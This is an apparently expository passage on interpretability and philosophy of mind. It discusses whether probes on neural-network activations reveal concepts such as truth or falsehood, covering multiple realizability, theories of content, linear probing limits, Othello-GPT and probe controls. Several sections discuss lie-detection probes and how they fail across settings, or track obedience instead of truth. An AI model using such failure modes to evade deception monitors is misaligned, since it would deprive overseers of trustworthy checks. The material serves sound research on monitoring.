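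A probe for truth may need one direction in layer 12 and another in layer 20. The states in the two layers occur together on the same input, and one may help to cause the other, so they are more like successive stages of a single process than like the alternative brain states that realize pain in humans and octopuses. A bridge law has to name the layer, but that is no sign that the concept is disjunctive.

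A single network might mark a sentence as false in one way when it is playing a role and in another when it is doing arithmetic. Kim allows that one system can have alternative mechanisms for the same state, in which case the physical side of even a local bridge law is a disjunction. This possibility is the most troublesome for anyone monitoring a single model, because restricting the claim to that model doesn't remove it.

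### Do different networks converge?

Multiple realizability would be less of a practical problem if different networks tended towards the same internal states. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if they were trained on different data. The related natural abstraction hypothesis is that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts.

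Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, devised a test of whether two models solve a task by the same method, even when nobody knows what that method is. They first make variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a model's activation vectors are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Two sets of vectors are close if a linear transformation can turn one into the other fairly well. If a model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0. If the variant and the other model are each closer half the time, so that closeness doesn't distinguish them, the score is 1.

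Sun and Toneva tried the test on networks whose solutions they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand and made 100 networks for each. Four of the solutions sort the list and check the result, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their answers alone would hardly have shown which method each one used. The test did distinguish the methods. Networks with the same solution scored high against each other, different sorting solutions scored 0.43 on average, and sorting against counting scored 0.01.

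This multiple realization was produced deliberately, so Sun and Toneva also tested whether ordinary training produces it, using pretrained language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. Earlier researchers had studied the same models component by component and also found that the families use different mechanisms.

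So the answer seems to depend on which models are compared. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets) were found to be equivalent despite their difference in size. In Kim's terms, the Pythia family behaves rather like a species. A researcher who studied the small model would have some reason to expect the same mechanism in the large one, but much less reason to expect it in GPT-2.

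The result is evidence against the idea that all language models converge on the same method for even a simple task. It is weaker evidence against the Platonic hypothesis, which is about what happens as models become more capable, because these models are tiny by 2026 standards. Still, the pairs from different families that looked unusually similar involved Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters rather than the largest ones, which is unexpected if size drives convergence. Sun and Toneva don't have a firm explanation for this.

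Some evidence, however, suggests that very different systems pick up some of the same structure. McGrath and Russin cite studies in which artificial networks predicted human brain responses well in several domains, and others in which researchers reconstructed the grammatical structure of sentences from the internal states of language models. But one system's states can help predict another's if both track the same features of the input, even if they use those features differently.

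### When a probe works in one setting and fails in another

One of the lie-detection probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested did well on role-play but failed on the arithmetic questions with brackets. A defender of the probe could appeal to multiple realizability and say that the probe found one realizer of falsehood and that the network uses another for the bracket questions.

A toy network illustrates what this defence would predict. Suppose the network's state is (0, 0) for a true sentence in both role-play and arithmetic, but for a false sentence it is (1, 0) in role-play and (0, 1) in arithmetic. A probe trained only on role-play would learn to read the first entry. Because that entry is always 0 in arithmetic, the probe would give every arithmetic sentence a score of 0 and perform at chance.

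The real probe did much worse than chance. A probe would do this if it tracked obedience instead of truth, but not merely because it missed a second realizer. The appeal to multiple realizability therefore looks like an excuse in this case.

When a probe drops to about chance, the philosophical positions lead to different advice. A follower of Fodor would say that the failure does not show that the network lacks a representation of falsehood, any more than the first cheque showed that money was not a real category. But Fodor could point to Gresham's law, which applies to both wampum and cheques. His follower needs a regularity about falsehood that holds both where the probe works and where it fails, for example that the network avoids relying on sentences it represents as false in later reasoning. Without one, "falsehood" is just a name for whatever a growing collection of probes responds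 to.

Kim would recommend building and validating a separate probe for each setting. A probe's success on role-play would be no evidence that it works on arithmetic, just as green samples of jadeite are no evidence that nephrite is green. This is sound advice for anyone monitoring a deployed model, but it is difficult to apply. They would need to know which setting the model is in, and describing that setting in psychological terms would again be circular. A new setting may also have no validated probe.

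A sceptic about multiple realization would look for a better probe before accepting that falsehood has two realizers. The network may have one state for falsehood in both settings, and the first probe may have detected something that accompanies that state only in role-play. Researchers could test this by training one probe on both settings and checking whether it succeeds.

But a probe that works in both settings may still be detecting two different states. In the toy network, a probe that adds the two entries and sets its threshold at 0.5 classifies every sentence correctly in both settings. Although it uses a single direction, (1, 1), it detects a disjunction of two states. Kim makes the same point about pain when he says that giving a mixed disjunction a simple name does not make its members any more alike.

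A better check is to test the combined probe on a third setting it wasn't trained on. If it works there, and in a fourth and a fifth, we have some reason to think the category is projectible and the network's ways of representing falsehood have something in common. If it fails each time until someone adds the new setting to the training data, "falsehood" is like "jade". Researchers can also test what the states do with an interchange intervention. They could move the state that marks a sentence as false in role-play into an arithmetic question, and see whether it has the same effect on later layers as the arithmetic version. If it does, the two states differ less than the probes suggested. Otherwise, the states might still play the same role, each within its own setting, but to show that, someone would have to trace the effects of each state separately and explain why both deserve the label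 "false".

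## What makes a state represent one thing rather than another

A researcher who labels a state "false" makes a claim about what that state represents. A theory of content explains what makes such a claim true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, such a theory should explain why a thought is about blossoms forming and not about pigs flying. Philosophers developed these theories mostly with people and animals in mind, but the same question arises for a neural network's state, which is a list of numbers.

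### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that many philosophers accept and turns them into tests for language models. On her proposal, a network's activation vectors represent a property of the input if:

1. they carry information about the property,
2. the network uses this information to perform its task, and
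3. they could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She thinks of these as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as a complete definition.

Suppose a network must choose between "is" and "are" after "The keys on the table". One entry of its activation vector is nearly always 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and later layers make "are" more likely when the entry is 1. After "The key to the cabinets", the nearby plural "cabinets" sometimes pushes the entry to 1, and the network writes "are". All three conditions hold here, and we can explain the wrong verb by saying the entry misrepresented the subject as plural.

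Small changes to the example make one condition fail at a time.

**Use.** Later layers might take the subject's number from some other entry. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. The leftover entry still carries information, and it can still be wrong given how an earlier layer used it, but changing it no longer affects the verb.

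**Information.** A fault might set the entry at random while later layers go on choosing "are" whenever it is 1. They treat it as a sign of a plural subject, and it is wrong half the time, but it carries no information about the subject. (On Harding's wording the use condition fails too, since there is no information to use.)

**Misrepresentation.** Saying that the entry represents "whatever sets this entry to 1" can't help to explain why the network wrote "The key to the cabinets are", because the entry could never be wrong about that. This is true even though the entry carries perfect information about whatever sets it to 1, and the network uses that information.

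Many philosophers think a state can represent something only if it could be wrong. For example, a belief that today is sunny must be false if today is cloudy. *Representation in large language models* (2025), however, leaves misrepresentation off its list of criteria, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. A network could indeed represent the subject of a sentence correctly and still choose the wrong verb because of a later fault. But without some notion of error, it is hard to see how to decide whether a state represents "plural" or "whatever sets this entry to 1".

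Harding tests for information by checking whether a probe succeeds on new inputs. To test for use, researchers make the network's state less informative about the property, leave its information about other properties largely unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. If a network gives "is" 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent, removing information about whether the subject is singular or plural should bring the two closer to 50 per cent each. If the network instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the intervention has disturbed tense rather than number. Nobody knows exactly how later layers read the state, so Harding requires the information to drop for every plausible probe, which in practice means training several.

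Researchers test for misrepresentation by starting from a mistake the model makes. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone proposes this is because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, moving the state towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

These tests compare existing hypotheses. If two properties nearly always occur together, it may be impossible to change the information about one without changing the other. Harding accepts that in some such cases there may be no fact about which of the two the network represents.

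### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at passing flies and also at small pellets shot past it. The same visual state triggers the snap in both cases. The frog is mistaken about the pellet if that state means "fly", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing" or "fly or pellet".

Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The disjunction here is in what a single state might represent, whereas his argument about money concerned a disjunction of physical states that all realize one economic kind.

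Finding more correlations does not show which thing a state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain that a state activated by a dog also correlates with the light the dog reflects and with the pattern on the retina. If a horse in poor light also activates it, the state correlates better with "dog or horse in poor light" than with "dog". Any false alarm can be made to count as correct in this way, by adding its cause to the content.

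Experiments can narrow down which features matter. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which frogs hunted worm-shaped cardboard cutouts that moved like worms just as they hunted real worms. This suggests that frogs detect prey by its shape and movement, unless the cardboard triggers some other mechanism. But the experiments don't settle whether the frog represents the cutout correctly, as a worm-shaped moving thing, or wrongly, as food. Scientists have known for decades which part of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots, but they still debate what its activity represents.

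### What might settle the content

Fred Dretske explained representation in terms of information, but he distinguished representing something from merely carrying information about it, as tree rings do about a tree's age. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes his view as follows. A state carries information about something if it makes that thing certain under suitable background conditions, and it represents what it carried information about at the end of a learning period. If a frog met only flies while it was learning to hunt, its state could mean "fly", and if a pellet later triggered that state, the frog would be misrepresenting the pellet as a fly.

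A network's learning period ends when its developers stop adjusting the weights. On this view, a probe applied to the training data at that point would be good evidence of what a state represents. Few states make anything certain, though, and some later theorists require only that a state raise the probability of what it represents. Every fly the young frog met was also a small, dark, moving thing, so the learning period doesn't settle which of the two the frog's state represents.

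In teleological theories, what a state represents depends instead on its function, which is whatever explains why natural selection preserved the state. Ruth Millikan looks at how the "consumer" of a signal responds to it. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies her terms to monkey calls, where a call means whatever circumstance makes the listeners' response good for their survival. By this standard, the frog's state means something like "food", since snapping helps the frog only if it catches food.

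Karen Neander looks at what produces the state. On her view, toads have a state whose function is to respond to small, dark, moving objects, so it represents such objects. A pellet is one, so the toad's state is correct. Millikan and Neander can therefore agree on every fact about the toad's evolution and still disagree about whether it has made a mistake.

What a state represents can depend on exactly how its function is defined. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier compares Neander's idea that a state has the function of being caused by something with the idea that it has the function of varying with that thing, and finds that they give the state different contents. In a pond where nearly every small dark speck is prey, a state can vary with both specks and prey, even if only the speck's appearance causes it.

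Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can play the role of natural selection, because it keeps the weights that reduce the network's errors. They doubt it matters that mutations are random while changes to weights are not. To apply Neander's view to a network, researchers would look for the input features that activate a state and check that responding to them reduced errors in training. To apply Millikan's view, they would look at what later layers do with the state and ask under what conditions doing that reduced errors.

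In functional role theories, a state's content depends on how it interacts with other states. The evidence would be a pattern of effects, which researchers can express as a causal model. If a state means "plural", for example, it should favour "they" as well as "are". This works fairly well for grammar, but Harding notes that for things outside the text, the theory needs either an additional account of reference or roles that extend into the world.

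Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, examples that matched names of reddish colours with numerical codes, and it could then match names of blues with their codes. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as evidence that the model's colour concepts have much the same structure as ours. But they acknowledge that several sets of physical properties could share the same structure, so structure alone doesn't determine which set a state represents.

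On Nicholas Shea's account, a representation has a relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as correlation or correspondence, and takes part in internal processes that help the system perform a task. Selection, learning or a similar process must have stabilised that task. Someone applying this account to a network would have to identify the task, trace the computation and show which correlation explains the network's success.

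Identifying the task can be difficult because developers first train most language models to predict text and then train them further with different goals. Harding also points out that it is unclear whether a skill the model learns from examples in its prompt counts as stabilised.

Classical teleological theories hold that a state's content depends on its history of selection. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact duplicate of a man. On these theories, this Swampman's states have no content, because nothing selected them. A network with random weights that happened to match a trained network's would likewise represent nothing, though it would give the same answers. Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but holds that he would acquire it by learning from his successes and failures. If content depends on history in this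 way, a network's weights alone are not enough to determine what it represents.

No theory of what the frog's state represents has won general agreement. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve the problem and reports an apparent consensus that none is convincing.

### The wolf and the snow

In a hypothetical case, an image classifier learns to tell wolves from huskies, mostly from photos of wolves in snow and huskies on grass. One of its internal states switches on for wolves, so researchers label it "wolf", but they then find that it also switches on for huskies in snow. The table shows how the state's responses would count under three possible contents.

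| Photo | State | "Wolf" | "Snow" | "Wolf or snow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | On | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Wolf on grass | On | Correct | Error | Correct |
| Husky in snow | On | Error | Correct | Correct |
| Husky on grass | Off | Correct | Correct | Correct |

If a state switches on for both wolves and snow, the content with the fewest errors is "wolf or snow". Researchers could always get a perfect score by expanding the content to include whatever else switches the state on, so accuracy can't be the only standard.

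All three contents fit the photos taken in the usual settings equally well, so only the other two kinds of photo help us choose between them. If the state had stayed off for wolves on grass, "snow" would have been a much better hypothesis than "wolf". But the photos show that the state responds to both wolves and snow, though not whether its response to snow is an error.

Some interventions also fail to show what a state represents. If the answer "wolf" depends on the state, strengthening the state will make that answer more likely whatever the state represents. Copying the state from a wolf photo into the processing of a husky photo can be inconclusive too. Harding warns that this swap assumes the wolf photo's state is correct and that nothing else changes with it. If the wolf was standing in snow, the swap may also copy information about the snow.

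Harding's test for misrepresentation looks more promising. Researchers could reduce the state's activation when the network classifies a husky in snow and see whether the answer changes from "wolf" to "husky". If it does, the answer has improved, and the state had misrepresented the husky as a wolf. But the change counts as an improvement only because the task is to recognise wolves. If the task were to detect snow, the same change would have made the answer worse. Harding deliberately lets researchers specify the task, which makes the test usable but also means that some of the state's content comes from their description of the task.

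The training data can support that description, whereas biologists have no such record for frogs. If the developers included some huskies in snow with the label "husky", responding to snow led to errors in training, which is a good reason to call it a mistake now. But if every wolf and no husky stood in snow, a snow detector would have done just as well in training as a wolf detector, and the data would give no reason to choose between the two descriptions.

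Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, created this kind of situation with coloured shapes. They invented 18 classes of image, with names such as "dax", which differed in the shapes they contained, how the shapes were arranged and whether the edges were clean or fuzzy. In one version they also gave each class its own colour, which appeared in 99 per cent of its training images. They then tested classifiers on images where colour no longer indicated the class. Classifiers built on networks already trained on other images were still right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing. Even when colour and class had matched perfectly in training, these classifiers relied on shape about half the time. Nothing in the final round of training favoured shape over colour, so their use of shape probably came from the earlier round. An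 explanation that appeals to a network's history should therefore cover all of its training, including any that came before the task being studied.

Fodor's solution to the disjunction problem suggests another test. Painted mules can make someone think of zebras only because zebras do, but zebras would do so even if nobody had ever painted a mule, so Fodor concluded that the thought is about zebras. Researchers could try to remove the classifier's response to snow and see whether wolves on grass still activate the state, then remove its response to wolves and see whether snow still does. If the response to snow depends on the response to wolves but not the other way round, this supports "wolf". If each response survives without the other, the test favors neither, and "wolf or snow" remains possible.

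No photo could show whether a classifier's state represents "wolf" or "pattern of pixels typical of wolves". A photo of a very good model of a wolf might have exactly the same pixels as a photo of a real one, and the classifier would then compute the same numbers for both. Only a theory of content could justify choosing one interpretation over the other. Similarly, a direction labelled "true" could also be interpreted as representing "commonly asserted".

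Correlations are harder to trust in larger networks. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a target property grows with model size. When Gröger's group corrected for this, many of the similarities between models that had supported the Platonic representation hypothesis disappeared.

### From a property to a concept

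Even if the state represents wolves, the network may not have the concept of a wolf. A frog's state might represent flies equally well, but we wouldn't usually say that the frog has the concept of a fly. People can combine a concept with others, as in "grey wolf", and use it when nothing it applies to is present, as when someone thinks "if it were raining" on a dry day.

In 1998, Fodor set out five requirements for concepts. Concepts must act as causes and effects in the mind, and they must apply to things in the world. They must combine into thoughts and more complex concepts, which get their content from their parts. Many concepts must be learned, and different people must be able to have the same one. Lovering and Pavlick assumed the learning requirement was met and turned the rest into four tests, which they ran on five image networks using image classes they had invented. To belong to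 the class "dax", for example, an image had to contain ovals with clean edges in a horizontal row.

- **Grounding.** Changing a defining feature of an image should change the name the system gives it. Without the misleading colours, the systems named about 98 per cent of the images correctly.
- **Reuse.** A probe for "vertical" that has seen only ovals should also work on rectangles. When the probes had seen each feature in only one class, they scored around 75 per cent on new classes, well above chance. They did better after training on more classes.
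- **Modularity.** Removing the information about arrangement should leave the information about shape and edges intact. It largely did, though less reliably when the probes had seen few classes.
- **Causation.** After the same removal, the system should confuse classes that differ only in arrangement. All five networks failed this test, and the systems went on telling such classes apart far better than chance.

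Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may have a separate state for "dax" as a whole, and that the naming step uses that state instead of the states for its parts. That would be a serious problem for Fodor's account, which says that a complex concept depends on its parts.

But the method of removal may be at fault. Lovering and Pavlick used null-space projection, which finds a direction that separates the examples of a concept and flattens the vectors along it. After one round, a probe could no longer find the arrangement, but the classifier that named the images still could, so the information was still there in some form. After more rounds, the system got worse at everything, including shape and edges. Neither result meets Harding's conditions for testing use, which require the information to drop for every plausible probe while other information stays roughly the same. She criticises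 null-space projection because it doesn't guarantee that other information is preserved. It is also unclear whose concepts the test examined, because Lovering and Pavlick trained the naming step themselves and added it to the networks.

Later experiments on other networks have had more success in showing that internal states cause outputs. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules. Li's team used probes to identify whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they edited the state for a square, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even when no legal game could have led to it. Other researchers have since suggested that the network uses thousands of narrow rules, rather than a few general ones, to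 get from board to move. If so, the states for squares would still cause the network's predictions, but they would combine in a much less orderly way than Fodor had in mind.

In 2025, researchers traced computations in the commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it combined separately stored facts to answer questions in several steps. They also found that many of the same internal features were active for a concept in English, French and Chinese. These findings are better evidence of reuse than a probe that works on both ovals and rectangles, because the contexts differ more and the researchers also traced what the features did.

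It is harder to test whether a network can use a concept when nothing present fits it. In three of their four tests, Lovering and Pavlick kept the image fixed and worked on the internal state, which they call only a first step towards separating concepts from perception. One might test for the concept of falsehood by asking a network what would follow if some true sentence were false, and checking whether it uses the state that marks false sentences elsewhere. A state that switches on only when the network reads a false sentence would be more like the frog's fly detector.

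## Linear decodability: what a probe shows

Researchers who want to know whether a network represents a concept often start by training a linear probe, since they need little more than a set of labelled examples. In symbols, the weighted sum with a threshold becomes a rule on which the concept applies when

w · h + b > 0

where h is the activation vector, w is the list of weights (the probe's direction) and b is a constant. The toy lie detector, whose threshold was 1, has b = −1.

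To train a probe for falsehood, researchers label sentences as true or false, run the network on each and record the activation vector at one layer and token. An algorithm then adjusts w and b to reduce the probe's mistakes on some of these examples, without changing the network. Falsehood counts as linearly decodable if the probe does well on the remaining, held-out examples.

### Fitting 4,000 coin tosses

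The held-out test is essential because of a result Thomas Cover published in 1965. Cover counted the ways a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) can divide p points into two classes. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short derivation that assumes the points are in general position, meaning that in N dimensions, no point in any group of N or fewer is a weighted sum of the others.

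Let C(p, N) be the number of labellings of p points that a boundary through the origin can produce. Now add a point. For some of these labellings, a suitable boundary can pass exactly through the new point. Tilting it slightly one way or the other then puts the point in either class, so one labelling becomes two. Each remaining labelling leads to only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(p, N−1) of the labellings double, and

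C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1)

A single point has two labellings. Starting from there and applying the rule repeatedly gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

For three points in a plane, this is 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 possible labellings. When there are no more points than dimensions, the sum in brackets includes every term and equals 2^(p−1), so the boundary can produce all 2^p labellings.

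Language models commonly have activation vectors with 4,096 entries. A linear probe on such vectors can fit any labelling of 4,000 sentences as "deceptive" or "not deceptive", even one assigned by coin toss, provided the vectors are in general position. Perfect training accuracy on 4,000 examples is therefore no evidence that the network represents deception. With 8,192 examples, a probe could still fit exactly half of all possible labellings, but with 10,000 it could fit practically none. Testing the probe on held-out sentences reveals the problem at any training-set size, because a probe trained on coin-toss labels would be right on only about half of them.

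### Information that a weighted sum misses

A linear probe can also fail when the information is there. Suppose one entry of a network's state is 1 if a sentence contains "not", and another is 1 if the claim without the "not" is false. The sentence as a whole is false when exactly one of the two entries is 1. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or. A linear probe for falsehood would have to satisfy four conditions:

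- (0, 0) is true, so b ≤ 0
- (1, 0) is false, so w₁ + b > 0
- (0, 1) is false, so w₂ + b > 0
- (1, 1) is true, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b is also greater than 0, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights works, even though the two entries determine whether the sentence is false. If a later layer adds an entry that holds the product of the two, the weights (1, 1, −2) with b = −0.5 classify every case correctly. So whether a concept is linearly decodable depends partly on how much of the computation the network has done by the layer being probed.

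One reason to still prefer linear probes is that they can compute very little themselves. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes the opposite extreme, a "probe" powerful enough to recover the network's input and compute the answer from scratch. We would learn very little about the network from its success.

A second reason is that a later layer can extract a linearly decodable property in a single step, because each neuron in an MLP starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. The network can also use properties that aren't linearly decodable, since each neuron then applies a non-linear function to its sum, and a layer of such neurons can compute exclusive-or.

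### Are concepts directions?

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In the classic example, the difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Successful probes and steering experiments also support the hypothesis.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure how close to parallel such directions are. Take a network that sees red and blue shapes. Subtracting its average state for red circles from its average state for red squares gives a direction for "square", and the blue shapes give another. Yang and colleagues' score, α, is the cosine of the angle between the two directions: 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For a probe trained on red shapes and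 tested on blue ones, they derive

error rate ≈ Φ(−k × α)

where k measures how far apart the blue shapes are compared with their random scatter along the probe's direction, and Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability. With k = 2, the probe errs on about 2 per cent of blue shapes if α is 1, on 16 per cent if α is 0.5, and on half if α is 0. If α is negative, the probe does worse than chance. This is a useful way to think about the lie detector that ranked the bracket answers backwards. The difference between false and true answers apparently ran against the probe's direction in the new setting.

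Earlier theorists had argued that α reaches 1 by the end of training. In an image network that Yang and colleagues trained, it rose, fell and levelled off well below 1. To explain such curves they solved the equations for a simplified network without non-linear functions. The final value there depends on the data:

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

Here νₓ is how strongly the inputs vary with particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to how strongly they vary with shape alone, and ν_y is the same measure for the target outputs. The directions end up parallel if either is 0, and α ends at 0.6 if both are 0.25. Starting from smaller weights raises α's peak during training but not its final value. Extra layers help when the outputs are more orderly than the inputs.

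Non-linear functions tend to weaken the alignment. When Yang and colleagues removed one from the MLP just before the states they measured in Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model, α rose for all 18 of the bilingual concepts they tested, such as the difference between an English word and its Spanish translation, and probes transferred about one percentage point better on average. This evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which how closely concepts lie along directions depends on the data and the network's design. It counts against a strict version, because a probe's direction may be right for red shapes but slightly wrong for blue ones.

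### Othello-GPT

The best-known test of the hypothesis uses the board game Othello, in which Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. They could read and edit the network's board state.

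The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that begin with one particular opening, and its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

The probes that read the board with an error rate of 1.7 per cent were small non-linear neural networks. On an untrained network with random weights, their error rate stayed above 25 per cent. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20 per cent on the trained network, not much better than their 27 per cent on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, though not in a simple linear form.

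Nanda doubted this and examined individual neurons. One of them responded when square D1 was white and E2 was black, but only on every other move. On the moves in between it responded to the same squares with the colours swapped. The network predicts moves for both players, and the neuron was tracking which discs belonged to the player about to move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, followed this up with a comparison of probes:

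| Probe | Labels for each square | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The network and its activations were the same in every row. Linear probes failed on black and white because a disc's colour is an exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is: a disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. The direction for "black" on one player's turns is roughly opposite to the direction on the other's, so a single probe trained on all the moves gets contradictory examples. Nanda found that a linear probe trained only on alternate moves was nearly perfect on those moves, and that it worked reasonably well on the others when its output was flipped. Nanda suspects that the non-linear probes computed whose turn it was and combined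 this with "mine" and "yours".

The network also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for a square to the network's state to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board and counted missing and illegal moves as errors. The average was 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The older method, editing through the non-linear probe, gave 0.12, so adding the direction worked at least as well.

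In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the obvious concepts to test. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a 2023 study of the same kind of network, explains that the legality of a move depends only on which discs are the player's and which are the opponent's. Beforehand, though, the result was in doubt. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the underlying representation was linear, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both studies, had expected it to be truly non-linear. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

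The board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often settled on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board. It may use simpler rules when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changed its predictions in this phase, so the network seems to use both the board representation and simpler rules.

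This case shows that a linear probe's result depends on the concept tested. The labels "black" and "white", together with whose turn it is, describe exactly the same boards as "mine" and "yours". Yet it would have been wrong to conclude from the failure with "black" and "white" that the network had no linear representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" and give an example from physics. The gravitational force between two bodies depends on the square of their distance. If a neuron's activation equals that square, one can call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, and nothing in the neuron makes one description more correct than the other.

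### How much of the work does the probe do?

Researchers who studied grammar in earlier language models developed several checks on probes in 2019 and 2020. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a probe might memorise which words are usually nouns or verbs. Testing the probe on held-out sentences doesn't rule this out, because they mostly contain the same words. So Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained a second probe on these labels. They defined selectivity as the first probe's accuracy minus the second's.

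A linear probe on vectors from a model called ELMo scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A non-linear probe scored 97.3 and 92.8, so its selectivity was only 4.5, and it could have done nearly as well by memorising words. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but less selective.

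Researchers still use the method. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a 2026 study, trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe might only have detected position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the control probes, which suggests that they detected more than position. A truth probe likewise needs a control that tests for the specific shortcut that might explain its accuracy. For example, assigning random labels to words would not have revealed that a lie detector was tracking obedience.

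Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the distinction between a probe that reads a property and one that learns it. They argue that to measure how much information the vectors carry, one should use the most accurate probe available, since a weaker one only underestimates the amount. But a network computes its vectors from the sentence, and processing cannot add information about the sentence's grammar. If different sentences always produce different vectors, none is lost either, so the vectors contain exactly as much of this information as the sentence did. By this standard, finding that a network "contains" grammatical information is not a discovery, because the information would be there however hard it was to extract.

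This objection is correct about information, so a linear probe must instead measure how easily that information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues call for a more formal definition of that ease, and Voita and Titov (2020) offer one in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels. To give Bob the labels, she can send him a probe and whatever he needs to correct its mistakes. The fewer bits this takes, the more easily the property can be extracted from the vectors. For ELMo's first layer, a standard non-linear probe was 97.5 per cent accurate on real parts of speech and 91.9 per cent on Hewitt and Liang's random ones. The message lengths differed much more, at 85,000 bits for the real labels and 470,000 for the random ones.

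The measure has the advantage of penalizing a simple non-linear rule only slightly more than a linear one, rather than drawing a sharp line at linear probes. But it doesn't show whether the network itself ever extracts the property.

### Readable but unused

Networks carry information that they don't use. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites experiments by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues in which probes detected linguistic properties that the network's task had not required. The study itself removes a property from the network's state and observes the effect. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the steps. Researchers check that the property is present, remove it, compare the damage with that from removing an equal amount of random information, and test whether putting the property back restores performance. The random comparison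 is needed because almost any large enough deletion makes a network perform worse.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models*, a 2026 study, examined only trials where a model had chosen the wrong candidate from about 50. A linear probe on the model's last layer could still identify the right candidate 74 per cent of the time. This is striking because a language model computes its output scores from the last layer with little more than weighted sums, so the right answer was available in a convenient format.

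The largest recent comparison of reading with steering is *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, September 2026), which tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. At each point, Xun trained probes on four kinds of question, then added each probe's direction to the network's state to see whether this raised the right answer's score relative to the alternatives. Xun compared the effect with that of adding random directions of the same length.

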